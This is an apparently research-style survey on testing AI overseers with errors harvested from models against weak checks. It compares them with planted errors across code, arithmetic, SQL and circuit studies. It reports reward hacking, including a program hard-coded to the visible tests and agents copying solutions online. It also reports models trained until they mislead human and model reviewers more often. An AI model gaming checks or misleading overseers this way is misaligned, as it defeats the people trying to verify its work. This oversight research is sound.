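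For code, different parts of one test suite can serve as different weak checks. *UniCode* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 492 programming problems with three types of test input: random inputs, adversarial inputs such as extremely long sequences, and small corner cases designed to reveal subtle mistakes. It reports how much each type lowers each model's score. A program that causes such a drop fails that type but passes the other two, so an experimenter would harvest it by making the other two types visible and hiding that one.

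| Tests hidden from the weak check | Harvested errors from Claude Sonnet 4 | Harvested errors from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.5% of programs | 2.3% |
| Adversarial | 13.1% | 5.6% |
| Corner cases | 5.1% | 8.9% |

With these older models, the yield depends on both the check and the generator. Hiding the adversarial tests would give more than twice as many errors from Claude Sonnet 4 as from GPT-5, while hiding the corner cases would give more from GPT-5. The kind of error would also depend on which tests are hidden. Many programs that fail only the adversarial tests are probably too slow or break at extreme values, and an overseer who never considers running time would miss the slow ones. Programs that fail only the corner cases have mistakes that show up on small inputs, which an overseer could work through by hand.

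Some of these harvested errors would be correct programs that failed faulty tests, because about 5% of the test cases that the *UniCode* method generated for another dataset were wrong. Hiding the random tests would be the riskiest choice, since it yields so few errors that a few bad tests could produce a large share of them.

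## Outputs selected or trained to pass the weak check

A weak check used only as a filter does not change what the generator writes. But developers also use checks to pick a model's best attempt, to steer a search for better attempts, and to train the model. In these cases, the errors that get through depend on *selection pressure*, which is how strongly developers have selected outputs or trained the generator for high scores on the weak check. There are four degrees of selection pressure.

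| Degree | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping whatever passes | The experimenter draws samples and drops those that fail | Dong's 110 programs that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones |
| Best of n | The experimenter draws n samples and keeps the one with the highest score | OpenAI's ranking of convincing wrong answers |
| Repeated search | The best outputs go back to the generator, which writes new versions of them | *SpecBench*, where agents revised programs until the visible tests passed |
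| Training | The check's scores change the generator itself | The experiments by Wen and by Zhou described below |

### How far selection moves the outputs

Suppose a generator produces an output y with probability p(y), and a share P of its outputs pass the check. A pass/fail filter leaves the generator's own distribution conditioned on passing, so y has probability p(y)/P if it passes and zero if it fails. Drawing more samples makes the filtered set larger but does not change the mix, so an error that makes up one in a thousand passing outputs remains at that rate.

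The usual measure of how far selection has moved a distribution is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each selected output, it takes the number of times likelier selection has made that output, then averages the natural logarithms of these numbers. The unit is the nat. A filter makes every surviving output 1/P times as likely, so

**divergence of a pass/fail filter = −ln P**

Of the hundred invented wrong programs in the previous section, 27 passed the visible tests. Keeping only those 27 made each one 3.7 times as likely, and the KL divergence of the harvested errors from the full hundred is −ln 0.27, or 1.31 nats.

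Taking the best of n has no such fixed value. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the bound

**divergence of best of n ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n**

The bound is 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing with n. The next table is for a score that ranks all wrong outputs without ties. Its last column shows how often each method selects an output from the top 1%, where the most convincing errors would be.

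| Selection | Divergence in nats | Selected outputs from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% |
| Keep the top 27% | 1.31 | 3.7% |
| Best of 9 | 1.31 | 8.6% |
| Best of 16 | 1.84 | 15% |
| Best of 100 | 3.62 | 63% |

Keeping the top 27% and taking the best of nine have the same divergence, but best of nine selects from the top 1% more than twice as often. The filter is equally likely to select any output that passes it, while best of n favours higher scores even among outputs that would pass the filter. An experimenter should therefore report the method as well as the divergence.

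Ties in the check's scores keep the divergence of best of n below its bound. If the check only returns pass or fail and 27% of outputs pass, sixteen samples almost always include a pass, and the divergence is 1.26 nats. More samples bring it closer to the filter's 1.31 nats but never past it. A generator that often repeats the same outputs also limits the divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) bounds the divergence by an average in which an output that the generator writes half the time counts for at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

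Even with a pass/fail check, best of n can change a harvest, because it returns one output for every problem, including problems where few outputs pass. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write sixteen programs for each of 120 problems and judge its own programs. The model accepted about 47% of individual programs. When Zhou selected an accepted program for each problem that had one, the share accepted rose to about 88%, but the share that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. At least 59% of the selected programs were therefore wrong but accepted.

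Ranking outputs by plausibility also makes bad labels more common among those selected. Suppose that 5% of the outputs labelled wrong are in fact correct, and that these look more plausible than every real error. A filter that passes all of them and half of the real errors would raise their share to about 10%. Taking the most plausible of sixteen outputs would select a mislabelled one 56% of the time. Real scores separate the two groups less cleanly, but anyone who ranks errors by plausibility should read the top-ranked outputs before trusting their labels.

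No comparable formula exists for repeated search or training. Each round of a search starts from the previous winners, so the generator gets prompts it would not otherwise have received. Training can move the generator much further from its original distribution. Best of n needs about 60,000 samples per selected output to reach a divergence of 10 nats, whereas a generator trained that far would write such outputs on the first attempt.

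### A code model rewarded for passing two easy tests

In 2024, Wen and colleagues compared people's miss rates before and after a model was trained on a weak check. They used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model already trained to imitate reference solutions to APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. In a pilot, students checking programs wrote only about 2.4 tests per program, all simple. The researchers therefore rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, meaning the two that most of its programs had passed before this training.

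This reward for passing two easy tests predicted a student's approval better than passing the full test suite did. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.49 for the full suite and 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

Ten students then judged programs written before and after training, without knowing which were which, and could run the code on their own tests. In a parallel experiment, 35 readers judged a model based on Llama 2 that chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. Wen and colleagues trained one version of that model with a reward model that imitated human verdicts on such arguments, and another with a reward model that imitated general preferences between chatbot replies.

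| Task and reward | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | Rise in approval of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |
| Passage questions, verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Passage questions, chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The miss rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed cannot explain the rise. The students also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness does not explain it either.

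Before training, a wrong program usually failed the first test that a student wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests, even though the model had never seen those tests. They also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made them harder to read. In one case, only the trained model's program passed every test the student tried, although it passed just 26.8% of the full suite and the program from before training passed 58.3%. On the passage questions, the trained model invented more persuasive evidence and contradicted itself less.

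Selection alone could explain some of this. The untrained model must also have written some wrong programs that passed the two tests, and students would probably have missed more of those than of its other errors. If they missed 48% of those programs, training would have made such errors more common without making them any harder to catch. The two miss rates for programs do not show whether this happened, because they include wrong programs that failed the two tests.

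When Wen and colleagues rewarded full correctness instead, accuracy improved and the miss rate rose much less, so the weak reward seems responsible. They also tried to detect the errors with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. The probe did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment, although a similar probe had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them when a trigger appeared. A detector that works on deliberately induced errors may therefore fail on errors that arise from an imperfect reward.

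The study covers two tasks, small models that are now old, and one level of reviewer skill. With only ten students, the rise in their overall error rate on programs is barely significant (p = 0.049).

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the code and argue that major bugs may explain much of the result by making the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

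Oddly, the original paper's list of training inputs for the passage questions includes the question and the answer options but not the passage. If that list is complete, the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could raise its reward mainly by arguing better. The programming result is more relevant to harvesting because its reward was an actual weak check. It is best read as an example of what training on two easy tests can do to a small model, and it is not a reliable estimate of how large the effect would be in other training.

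### Training a model on its own verdicts

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou used a model judge as the weak check. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each question in a set of school arithmetic problems and judged them without a reference answer. It was then trained by self-play to prefer the answers it had accepted to the ones it had rejected. After training, it accepted 94% of its own answers to test questions, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The share of all answers that were wrong but accepted, and so could be harvested, rose from about half to about 72%.

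Accuracy was so low because Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning to leave room for errors. The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a more accurate generator lowers the maximum gap. When the models could reason before answering and got 76% to 88% right, the gap reached only 9 to 13 percentage points.

Zhou gave both sets of answers to the original judge to find out whether the answers or the judge had changed. On a sample of 128 questions, the judge's miss rate rose from 65% to 89%. Models that played no part in the training also accepted more wrong answers. Gemma-3-12B's miss rate rose from 76% to 92%, Qwen3-14B's from 57% to 77%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 48% to 57%. An experimenter therefore can't assume that other judges will catch errors trained to fool one judge as often as they catch ordinary errors.

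Using several judges as the reward did not help. When Zhou trained the generator to satisfy three judges at once, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge, which Zhou kept out of the training, missed 56% of wrong answers before training and 85% after. With Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge, however, acceptance rose without any gain in accuracy in only three of five runs, and did not rise in the other two.

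### Making the judge answer first

The remedy that worked in Zhou's experiments was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was judging. Its miss rate then fell to 1.2%, even though it could see the other answer throughout. Merely telling it to recompute the result left the miss rate at 72%.

A judge that solves each problem independently and accepts only answers matching its own will miss a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its miss rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. The judge told to recompute missed 72% of wrong answers, so it cannot have been working independently of the answer it was shown.

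Committing to an answer first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. In the experiment with sixteen programs per problem, it reduced the gap between acceptance and correctness from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For the smallest judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points. The method is weakest on tasks that the overseer cannot do, where oversight matters most. It also needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out most reports and proofs.

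Gozel tested the same remedy on code, using repeated search instead of training. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight solutions to a small Python task, an evaluator scored them, and the next eight started from the best two. Twelve rounds produced 96 candidates. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which judged the solutions with a widely used evaluation tool set up as its documentation recommends. Gozel counted candidates that scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden test.

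On a task that involved merging intervals, there were 90 such candidates in one run and 93 in the other. The function had to merge intervals that overlap or touch, so (1, 2) and (2, 3) become (1, 3). The winning program used this condition:

```python
current_start <= last_end + 1
```

The condition also merges (1, 2) and (3, 4), although there is a gap between 2 and 3. It would be right for whole days on a calendar, which may be why it looks natural. Every program passed the visible tests, which included only intervals that really touch. Opus 4.8 found the condition, correctly described what it did, and cited it as a reason for full marks.

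When asked to solve the task itself, Opus 4.8 succeeded in only one of three attempts, and its programs contained variants of the same misconception. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, succeeded in all three. With Haiku as the judge, only four of 96 candidates scored well but failed the hidden tests. A judge's ability to detect an error can thus depend more on whether it can solve the particular task than on its general ability.

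The gap between the score and the hidden tests opened in the first round, before the search had selected anything. The search apparently preserved a mistake that the generator made unprompted and produced many versions of it, so the two high counts don't mean that the search found 183 different errors. After removing duplicates, an experimenter might have only one or two items for a harvested set.

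When Opus 4.8 had to commit to a solution first, the number of highly rated wrong candidates on the interval task fell to zero in both runs, because the solution it committed to happened to be correct. On a task of reading durations written as text, the same change raised the number from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other. The judge's own solution accepted malformed durations, so candidates with the same fault matched it. In one run, the final programs passed two-thirds of the hidden tests on average, exactly the share that the judge's solution passed. In the other run, they passed 96%.

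Gozel suggests having the judge solve each task a few times beforehand and running its solutions on hidden tests. This cost pennies and correctly indicated which tasks were risky. But the experiment covers only four small tasks, and the generator solved two of them so reliably that no errors could appear. The main comparisons have two runs each, and those with the smaller judge have one. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses evaluators, though others can check the counts against the published records.

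### Honest slips and exploited tests

The interval program contains an honest mistake, and the search kept it because the check couldn't see it. Other programs pass because the generator has aimed at the check and not at the task, which is usually called reward hacking. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and colleagues warn that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. They illustrate the difference with programs by Qwen3-8B. One of them amounts to this:

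```python
def sum_squares(lst):
    if lst == [1, 2, 3]:
        return 6
    if lst == [1, 4, 9]:
        return 14
    return 0
```

The two lists are the inputs of the two visible tests, and the program does nothing else. Another program by the same model calculates how long a character in a game stays poisoned after a series of attacks. It uses a general method but handles overlapping attacks wrongly. For attacks at seconds 1 and 2 that each poison the character for two seconds, it returns 2 instead of 3. None of the visible tests has overlapping attacks, so the program passes them all. Both programs would enter a harvested set, but the second program's error is harder to detect because an overseer has to work through the code instead of just glancing at it.

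Khalifa and colleagues used a small GPT-5 model to tell such cases apart on a larger scale. The model flagged programs that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers that could not work in general. Its agreement with human labels ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a harvested set sorted this way still needs some human review.

Training can change the proportions of the two kinds. Khalifa and colleagues trained models on the arithmetic puzzles described earlier, where tampering with the test file also earned the reward. They then gave the models ordinary Python problems from HumanEval. The monitor's flag rate among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B programs that passed the visible tests rose from 4% before any training to 41% afterwards. On harder LeetCode problems, the rate reached only 10%.

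Before training on the puzzles, the models had learned from o4-mini's passing attempts at the same puzzles, only about 1.2% of which involved cheating. Just two of eight models learned to cheat without that first step, but several more did with it, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. It hardly cheated when the cheating attempts were removed from the data first. Training on the outputs that pass a pass/fail filter increases selection pressure, while putting more samples through the filter does not.

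The size of a failure can help to separate slips from exploits. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents data-modelling tasks with an optional shortcut that raised the public score but was useless on hidden data. Model judges labelled the runs as reward hacking in 57% of their verdicts. On the task scored by accuracy, 69% of the runs judged honest also did worse on the hidden data, but their median drop was half a percentage point, compared with 25 points for the other runs. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this difference doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. Size is a poorer guide for programs, because an honest attempt that is too slow may fail most hidden tests, while a program with a few hard-coded exceptions may fail only a handful.

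Reward hacking does not always produce errors. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, distinguishes ordinary errors, which pass passively because tests are weak, from reward hacking, in which the model actively exploits the check, such as by finding the real fix online. In its records of coding agents, 4.3% of runs retrieved material containing a solution, and 72% of these passed the tests, compared with 60% of all runs. A copied fix may well be correct, in which case it also passes the stronger check and is not harvested, even though the agent cheated. An overseer would have to see how the agent worked to object to it.

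### When an error stops being natural

Harvested errors are valuable because nobody inserted them, but strong selection makes that claim less clear. On one view, held by Wen and colleagues, an error is natural as long as the generator was attempting the task and nobody told it to make a mistake. They contrast their work with studies that prompted models to deceive or used rewards designed for exploitation, and describe the errors they study as an unintended result of standard practice. Training on imperfect tests is common. According to *The Verification Horizon*, test results are widely regarded as the most reliable reward for software tasks. If such training made an error unnatural, few errors by current coding models would count as natural.

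The opposing view is that an error stops being natural once the experimenter's choices have made it common. A commenter in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* argues that the bugs in the study by Wen and colleagues put it in the same category as research on "model organisms", models in which researchers deliberately create a fault to study it. The objection also applies to studies without bugs. A developer with 34 tests per problem would be unlikely to train on only the two easiest, and few people would suppress a model's reasoning on arithmetic. Errors produced under those conditions show what selection can produce, but they may be rare in models that people use.

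Both views have a point, but the selection should match the work that the overseer will do, as with the choice of weak check. If a team generates sixteen programs and sends only the one that a model judge rates highest to review, errors from best of sixteen are natural for that team, and testing with a plain filter would overstate its overseer's ability. The experimenter should therefore report the check, the number of samples, the number of search rounds, and whether the generator was trained on the same check or a similar one. Outsiders may be unable to find out whether a commercial model was trained this way.

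The experimenter can also measure the effect of ranking from a single batch of samples. For each problem, one set gets a randomly chosen harvested error and the other gets the highest-scoring one. If somebody has checked the labels in both sets, the difference between the overseer's miss rates on them is the effect of the ranking. To measure the effect of training, the experimenter can compare the generator before and after training, as Wen and colleagues did, but should first run both versions' outputs through the same weak check. Otherwise the comparison mixes errors that have become harder to catch with errors that have only become more likely to pass the check.

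## How well overseers catch harvested errors compared with planted ones

Harvesting takes many samples, two checks and a review of the labels, whereas a program can plant hundreds of errors in minutes. The extra work is worthwhile only if overseers respond differently to harvested errors than to planted ones.

Comparing miss rates from separate studies can't show whether harvested or planted errors are harder to catch, because the tasks and overseers also differ. In a fair comparison, the same overseer, under the same instructions, judges a correct version of each piece of work, one with a harvested error and one with a planted error. The overseer's false alarm rate must also stay the same, because an overseer that is more suspicious when judging one set of errors will catch more of them, even if they are no easier to spot.

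The planted errors need a stronger check too, since an edit meant to introduce an error may not change the result. If someone edits a query to count each customer only once, the total changes only if a customer appears more than once. Without the check, a harmless edit would enter the set as an error.

### Two kinds of bug in the same circuits

Mahmud made such a comparison on 42 circuit designs. For each design, the dataset contains a correct module, a faulty module that a model wrote, and a *mutant*, which is the correct module with one small change, such as a different operator.

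The model-written bugs came from attempts at a standard set of circuit exercises by Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open code-writing models. The weak check required only that a module compile and have the right inputs and outputs. Both kinds of faulty module then had to fail a simulation that the correct module passed. Twelve models judged every module separately.

| | Model-written bugs | Mutants |
|---|---|---|
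| Missed by all twelve models together | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Missed by Llama 3.3 70B | 9 of 42 | 4 of 42 |
| Missed by the other eleven | 19 of 462 (4.1%) | 5 of 462 (1.1%) |
| False alarm rate | 22.0% | 20.6% |

Ten of the twelve models missed more model-written bugs than mutants. GPT-4.1 missed one of each, and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one mutant and no model-written bugs. Both comparisons used the same correct modules, so the small change in the false alarm rate (about seven verdicts) was presumably run-to-run variation.

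Mahmud suggests that a mutant is easier to catch because it changes one visible symbol, while a model's bug is part of code that the model generated to look right. One bug from the main dataset fits this explanation. The task was to build an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal, and the faulty module computes `~a ^ ~b`. In Verilog, `~` inverts a value and `^` gives 1 when two values differ. Inverting both inputs doesn't affect whether they differ, so the module outputs the opposite of what the task requires. Gemma 4 judged it correct, then worked through the logic in its explanation and concluded it was wrong. A mutant of the correct expression, `~(a ^ b)`, might be `~(a | b)`, which contains an OR that the task doesn't call for.

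Mahmud reports that the difference is highly significant (p < 0.001), but the test overstates the evidence because it treats the 504 verdicts of each kind as independent, when twelve models judged the same 42 designs. If verdicts on the same design had a correlation of 0.3, the 504 would be equivalent to about 117 independent verdicts, and the two miss rates would correspond to about seven and two misses out of 117. No single model's accuracy differed significantly between the two kinds once Mahmud corrected for testing twelve models. An experimenter would need about 380 errors of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large in one overseer.

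The difference is also small in absolute terms. The models missed about three times as many real bugs as mutants, but they caught more than 94% of the real ones. These bugs came from an older generator, and the modules in the dataset are at most 134 lines long. The weak check didn't test what a module does, so crude errors could pass it. Visible tests would have removed many of those errors, which could have raised or lowered the miss rate.

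### Planted and real errors in a database assistant

In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) report a much larger gap from their audit of a commercial system that answers questions about a company's records. A model writes a query in SQL, the standard database language, and explains the result in plain words. The system then scores the answer and shows it, shows it with a warning, or withholds it.

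Some of the checks behind the score are fixed rules, such as whether every table in the query exists. For others, a second model judges the answer, for example on whether it covers the whole question. The overseer here is the complete scoring system, and it misses a wrong answer if it shows it to the user, even with a warning.

GPT-5.1 answered 1,534 questions from BIRD, a public set of database questions with reference queries. After dropping unclear cases, Venkat and Anjali kept 1,515 answers, 410 of them wrong. They also planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. If the error changed the query, they ran the altered query and had the model rewrite its answer from the new results, so the text still matched the data.

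| Source of the errors | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers withheld | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, four kinds that fixed rules cover | 100% | 35–40% | 60–65 points |
| Planted, four kinds that need a model's judgement | 70–90% | 33–42% | 37–48 points |
| GPT-5.1's own mistakes | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8 points |

For the planted errors, the third column gives the share of the same answers that the system had withheld before anyone altered them. The last column matters most because a system that withheld 36% of all answers at random would catch 36% of the wrong ones. On real mistakes, this system did only slightly better than chance. The difference was about 6 points in two later runs, one on BIRD and one on Spider, an easier set of questions.

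The planted errors were easy for the system to catch because Venkat and Anjali took them from the list of faults the checks are designed to detect. For example, they replaced a table's name with one that does not exist, which a rule that looks up table names will almost always catch. But GPT-5.1 rarely invents tables. According to Venkat and Anjali, the mistake that matters in practice is a valid query that answers a different question from the one the user asked.

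One example is a question about how many sites in a state store a certain chemical. A reasonable query counts the rows whose location column names that state and returns 2. The true answer is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state in the site's code. No fixed rule would flag the error, because the table and column exist and the count is arithmetically correct.

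One of the checks looks for bad joins, where a query links two tables through columns that barely match. It caught all 60 planted bad joins, but 46.8% of GPT-5.1's own answers that it flagged were correct. Some planted errors were also caught by accident. The system withheld 70% of the answers from which Venkat and Anjali had removed rows or a column, but the check for missing parts fired on only 55%.

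The labels on the real answers are uncertain because GPT-5.4 assigned them by comparing each answer with the reference. When Venkat and Anjali later rebuilt the labelling procedure and applied it to the same answers, 114 labels changed from wrong to correct and 18 changed from correct to wrong. If the second set of labels is right, roughly 30% of the answers first labelled wrong were correct. The contamination formula then gives a withholding rate of about 47% for the truly wrong answers, instead of 43.7%, assuming the system treated the mislabelled ones like other correct answers. Bad labels therefore explain little of the gap between planted and real errors.

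Venkat and Anjali founded the company that sells the system, and they work there. Their main finding reflects badly on the product but also makes their proposed replacement score look better.

GPT-5.1's mistakes in this audit are natural errors but not strictly harvested ones, because they had not passed any weak check. Harvesting errors here would mean using the fixed rules as the weak check, keeping the wrong answers that passed, and testing whether a human reviewer or another model catches them.

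### Mistakes that a generator repeats

The replacement score depends mainly on agreement. The system asks GPT-5.1 each question five times and compares the shown answer's data with the other four results. In the second BIRD run, 249 of the shown answers were wrong. For 107 of these (43%), at least four of the five results agreed, counting the shown one. On Spider, the same was true of 40 of the 73 wrong answers.

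Checking whether five answers agree would catch nearly every planted error, because if the experimenter alters one answer, the other four are still the generator's originals. An experiment that used only planted errors would greatly overstate how well this check works, because it would leave out the mistakes that a model makes every time.

The same problem can affect an overseer that never sees other samples. It may share the generator's misunderstanding, as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it approved the function that merged intervals with a gap between them. An experimenter who plants an error at random is unlikely to choose one that the overseer would also judge correct. Detectors that read a model's internal activity can also do well only on induced errors, as did the probe that Wen and colleagues tried.

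### Planted errors can also be the harder ones

How hard planted errors are to catch depends on how they are planted, so these comparisons don't establish that they are always easier than real ones. Across the 50 designs with mutants in Mahmud's study, the twelve models missed the mutant in 10 of 600 cases. Six of those misses came from one type of change, which swaps the two outcomes of an if-then choice. The models missed 5.0% of these mutants, close to the 5.6% for real bugs on the 42 matched designs. They missed none in the 132 cases where the mutant swapped logical operators. An experimenter could have made the planted errors look about as hard as the real ones, or much easier, by choosing the type of change.

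People can plant subtler faults than a mutation program does. Mahmud's main dataset includes 17 faults that engineers had planted by hand for an earlier benchmark. In one of them, the code stores 20 in a four-bit field. The field can hold only 0 to 15, so the value becomes 4, which the circuit already uses for a different state. The module's output was wrong in 352 of 1,215 comparisons, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 mini both accepted the code.

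An experimenter can also filter planted errors, as OpenAI did by requiring that a model miss each inserted bug at least once in three attempts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of missing each bug in one half of a contractor's set and a 60% chance of missing each bug in the other half, for an average miss rate of 35%. The chance that it misses a bug at least once in three attempts is 27% in the first half and 94% in the second. Among the bugs that qualify, the average miss rate rises to 49%. Keeping only the bugs that the model missed all three times would raise it to nearly 60%.

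Filtering can also make natural errors easier to catch, as it did with the detected bugs in the CriticGPT study. A comparison of planted and natural errors therefore needs to describe how both sets were filtered. If the experimenter removes every planted error that the overseer finds easy and includes every natural error that a user has reported, the planted set will almost certainly be harder.

### Errors that harvesting seldom supplies

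Planting errors is sometimes the only practical way to test whether an overseer catches a particular kind. In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) built a set of engineering problems for which every intermediate result is known. To test their automatic checks, they had fifteen experts label each step of 300 solutions by five models. In solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found 178 wrong steps, of which 175 were calculation errors. The other three were too few to test whether the checks would detect a wrong principle.

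Gull and colleagues therefore planted 60 conceptual errors in sound solutions, each misstating a rule, formula or criterion without changing any number. They showed model judges each altered step and, separately, the original, and counted an error as caught only if the judge flagged the altered step and not the original. The checks that compare numbers found none of the 60, and each of four model judges labelled at most about a third as errors. The arithmetic check and a model judge together had found 36% of the natural wrong steps in solutions with correct answers. The two figures were counted differently, but they give no evidence that the planted errors were easier to catch.

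A harvest based on final answers misses errors in solutions that still end with the right number. Other errors, such as a security hole that a generator leaves once in 10,000 programs, are too rare to harvest in useful numbers. An overseer meant to prevent rare but serious failures needs to be tested on some of them, even if somebody has to write them.

Planting also lets the experimenter vary one property of an error at a time. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) used models to insert 357 errors into 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors were of four types (citation, numerical, mathematical and general), each with three levels of severity. A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal place of a result in the abstract, while a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100.

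An overall score would have hidden a weakness in catching citation errors. With long instructions, GPT-5.5 caught between 73% and 80% of the numerical, mathematical and general errors in the astrophysics papers, but only 18% of the citation errors. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, which always retrieves the cited papers, caught 47% of the citation errors. Claude Code, a coding agent, caught at most 27%. It could also have downloaded the cited papers, but the logs of its astrophysics runs show that it never did.

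Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that their list of error types may not match the natural errors in papers. A mismatch would affect the overall catch rate much more than the rate for each type. GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the planted errors in astrophysics, which included nearly equal numbers of each type. If half of the natural errors concerned citations and the rest were evenly divided among the other types, the same rates by type would give 47% overall. Natural errors may also be more or less subtle than the planted ones.

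### Knowing how many errors there are, and where

Another advantage of planting errors is that researchers know how many there are, so they can calculate a miss rate. They can't do this for faults that were already in the same study's unaltered papers. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 original astrophysics papers, and only about 3 were clearly false, so the papers seem to have contained real faults, or at least debatable points, before anyone inserted an error. But nobody knows how many more faults all the reviewers missed.

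Zubeldia and colleagues also report a "false-positive rate", which is the share of a reviewer's objections that are wrong. This differs from the false alarm rate as defined here. A reviewer that raises 99 valid objections and one false one has a false-positive rate of 1%, even if the false one was to the only sound paper it reviewed.

Experimenters who plant errors also have a record of each one, but most of Mahmud's bugs came without a description. Checking whether reviewers had rejected faulty modules for the right reason therefore required a separate audit of 1,309 explanations. Two models compared each explanation with the faulty module, the correct one and the simulation output. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked the 50 explanations that the models had judged false. The first two models each favoured explanations written by models from its own family.

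Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty modules, but the audit showed that it had identified the real fault in only 41%. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module that reset itself at the wrong time, but they objected to legal syntax and never mentioned the reset.

### Using both sources

Planted errors are a useful first test, because there is little point in testing an overseer on harvested errors if it can't catch simple planted ones. Passing that test is weaker evidence than failing it. When experts reviewed the 150 templates that generate Gull and colleagues' engineering problems, the researchers mixed in 20 defective ones without saying which they were. Three experts read each template, and all 60 verdicts on the defective ones were rejections. At least one expert also objected to 22 of the ordinary templates, but only 43 of the 66 verdicts on those 22 were rejections.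 Some of these objections may have been mistaken, and the count leaves out faults that nobody noticed. The perfect score on the planted defects shows that the experts were paying attention, but it doesn't give their miss rate on ordinary faults.

Planted errors may also be good enough for choosing between overseers. In Mahmud's study, the same three models were the most accurate on both the main dataset and the set with mutants, and another three were the least accurate on both. This is partly because the two sets share many correct modules and because most of the mistakes were false alarms, which don't depend on the source of the errors. The rankings might differ more for overseers that rarely raise false alarms.

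An experimenter needs harvested errors to estimate how many real errors will get past an overseer, and can then compare them with planted errors of the same kinds. Suppose an overseer misses 40% of harvested boundary errors but only 25% of boundary errors that the experimenter planted in correct outputs from the same generator. Planting then makes the overseer look better at catching boundary errors than it is. If the harvest contains no security holes and the overseer misses 10% of planted ones, that 10% is the only estimate available, but the boundary-error results are a reason to suspect it is too low. The suspicion is stronger if several other kinds of error show the same pattern.

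The experimenter should report the miss rates for planted and real errors separately. A combined rate depends on how many of each the experimenter included, and planted errors are so easy to make that they can outnumber real ones. In a combined set of 480 planted errors and 410 real ones, Venkat and Anjali's system would have withheld about 68%, although it withheld fewer than half of the real errors, which its own model had made.
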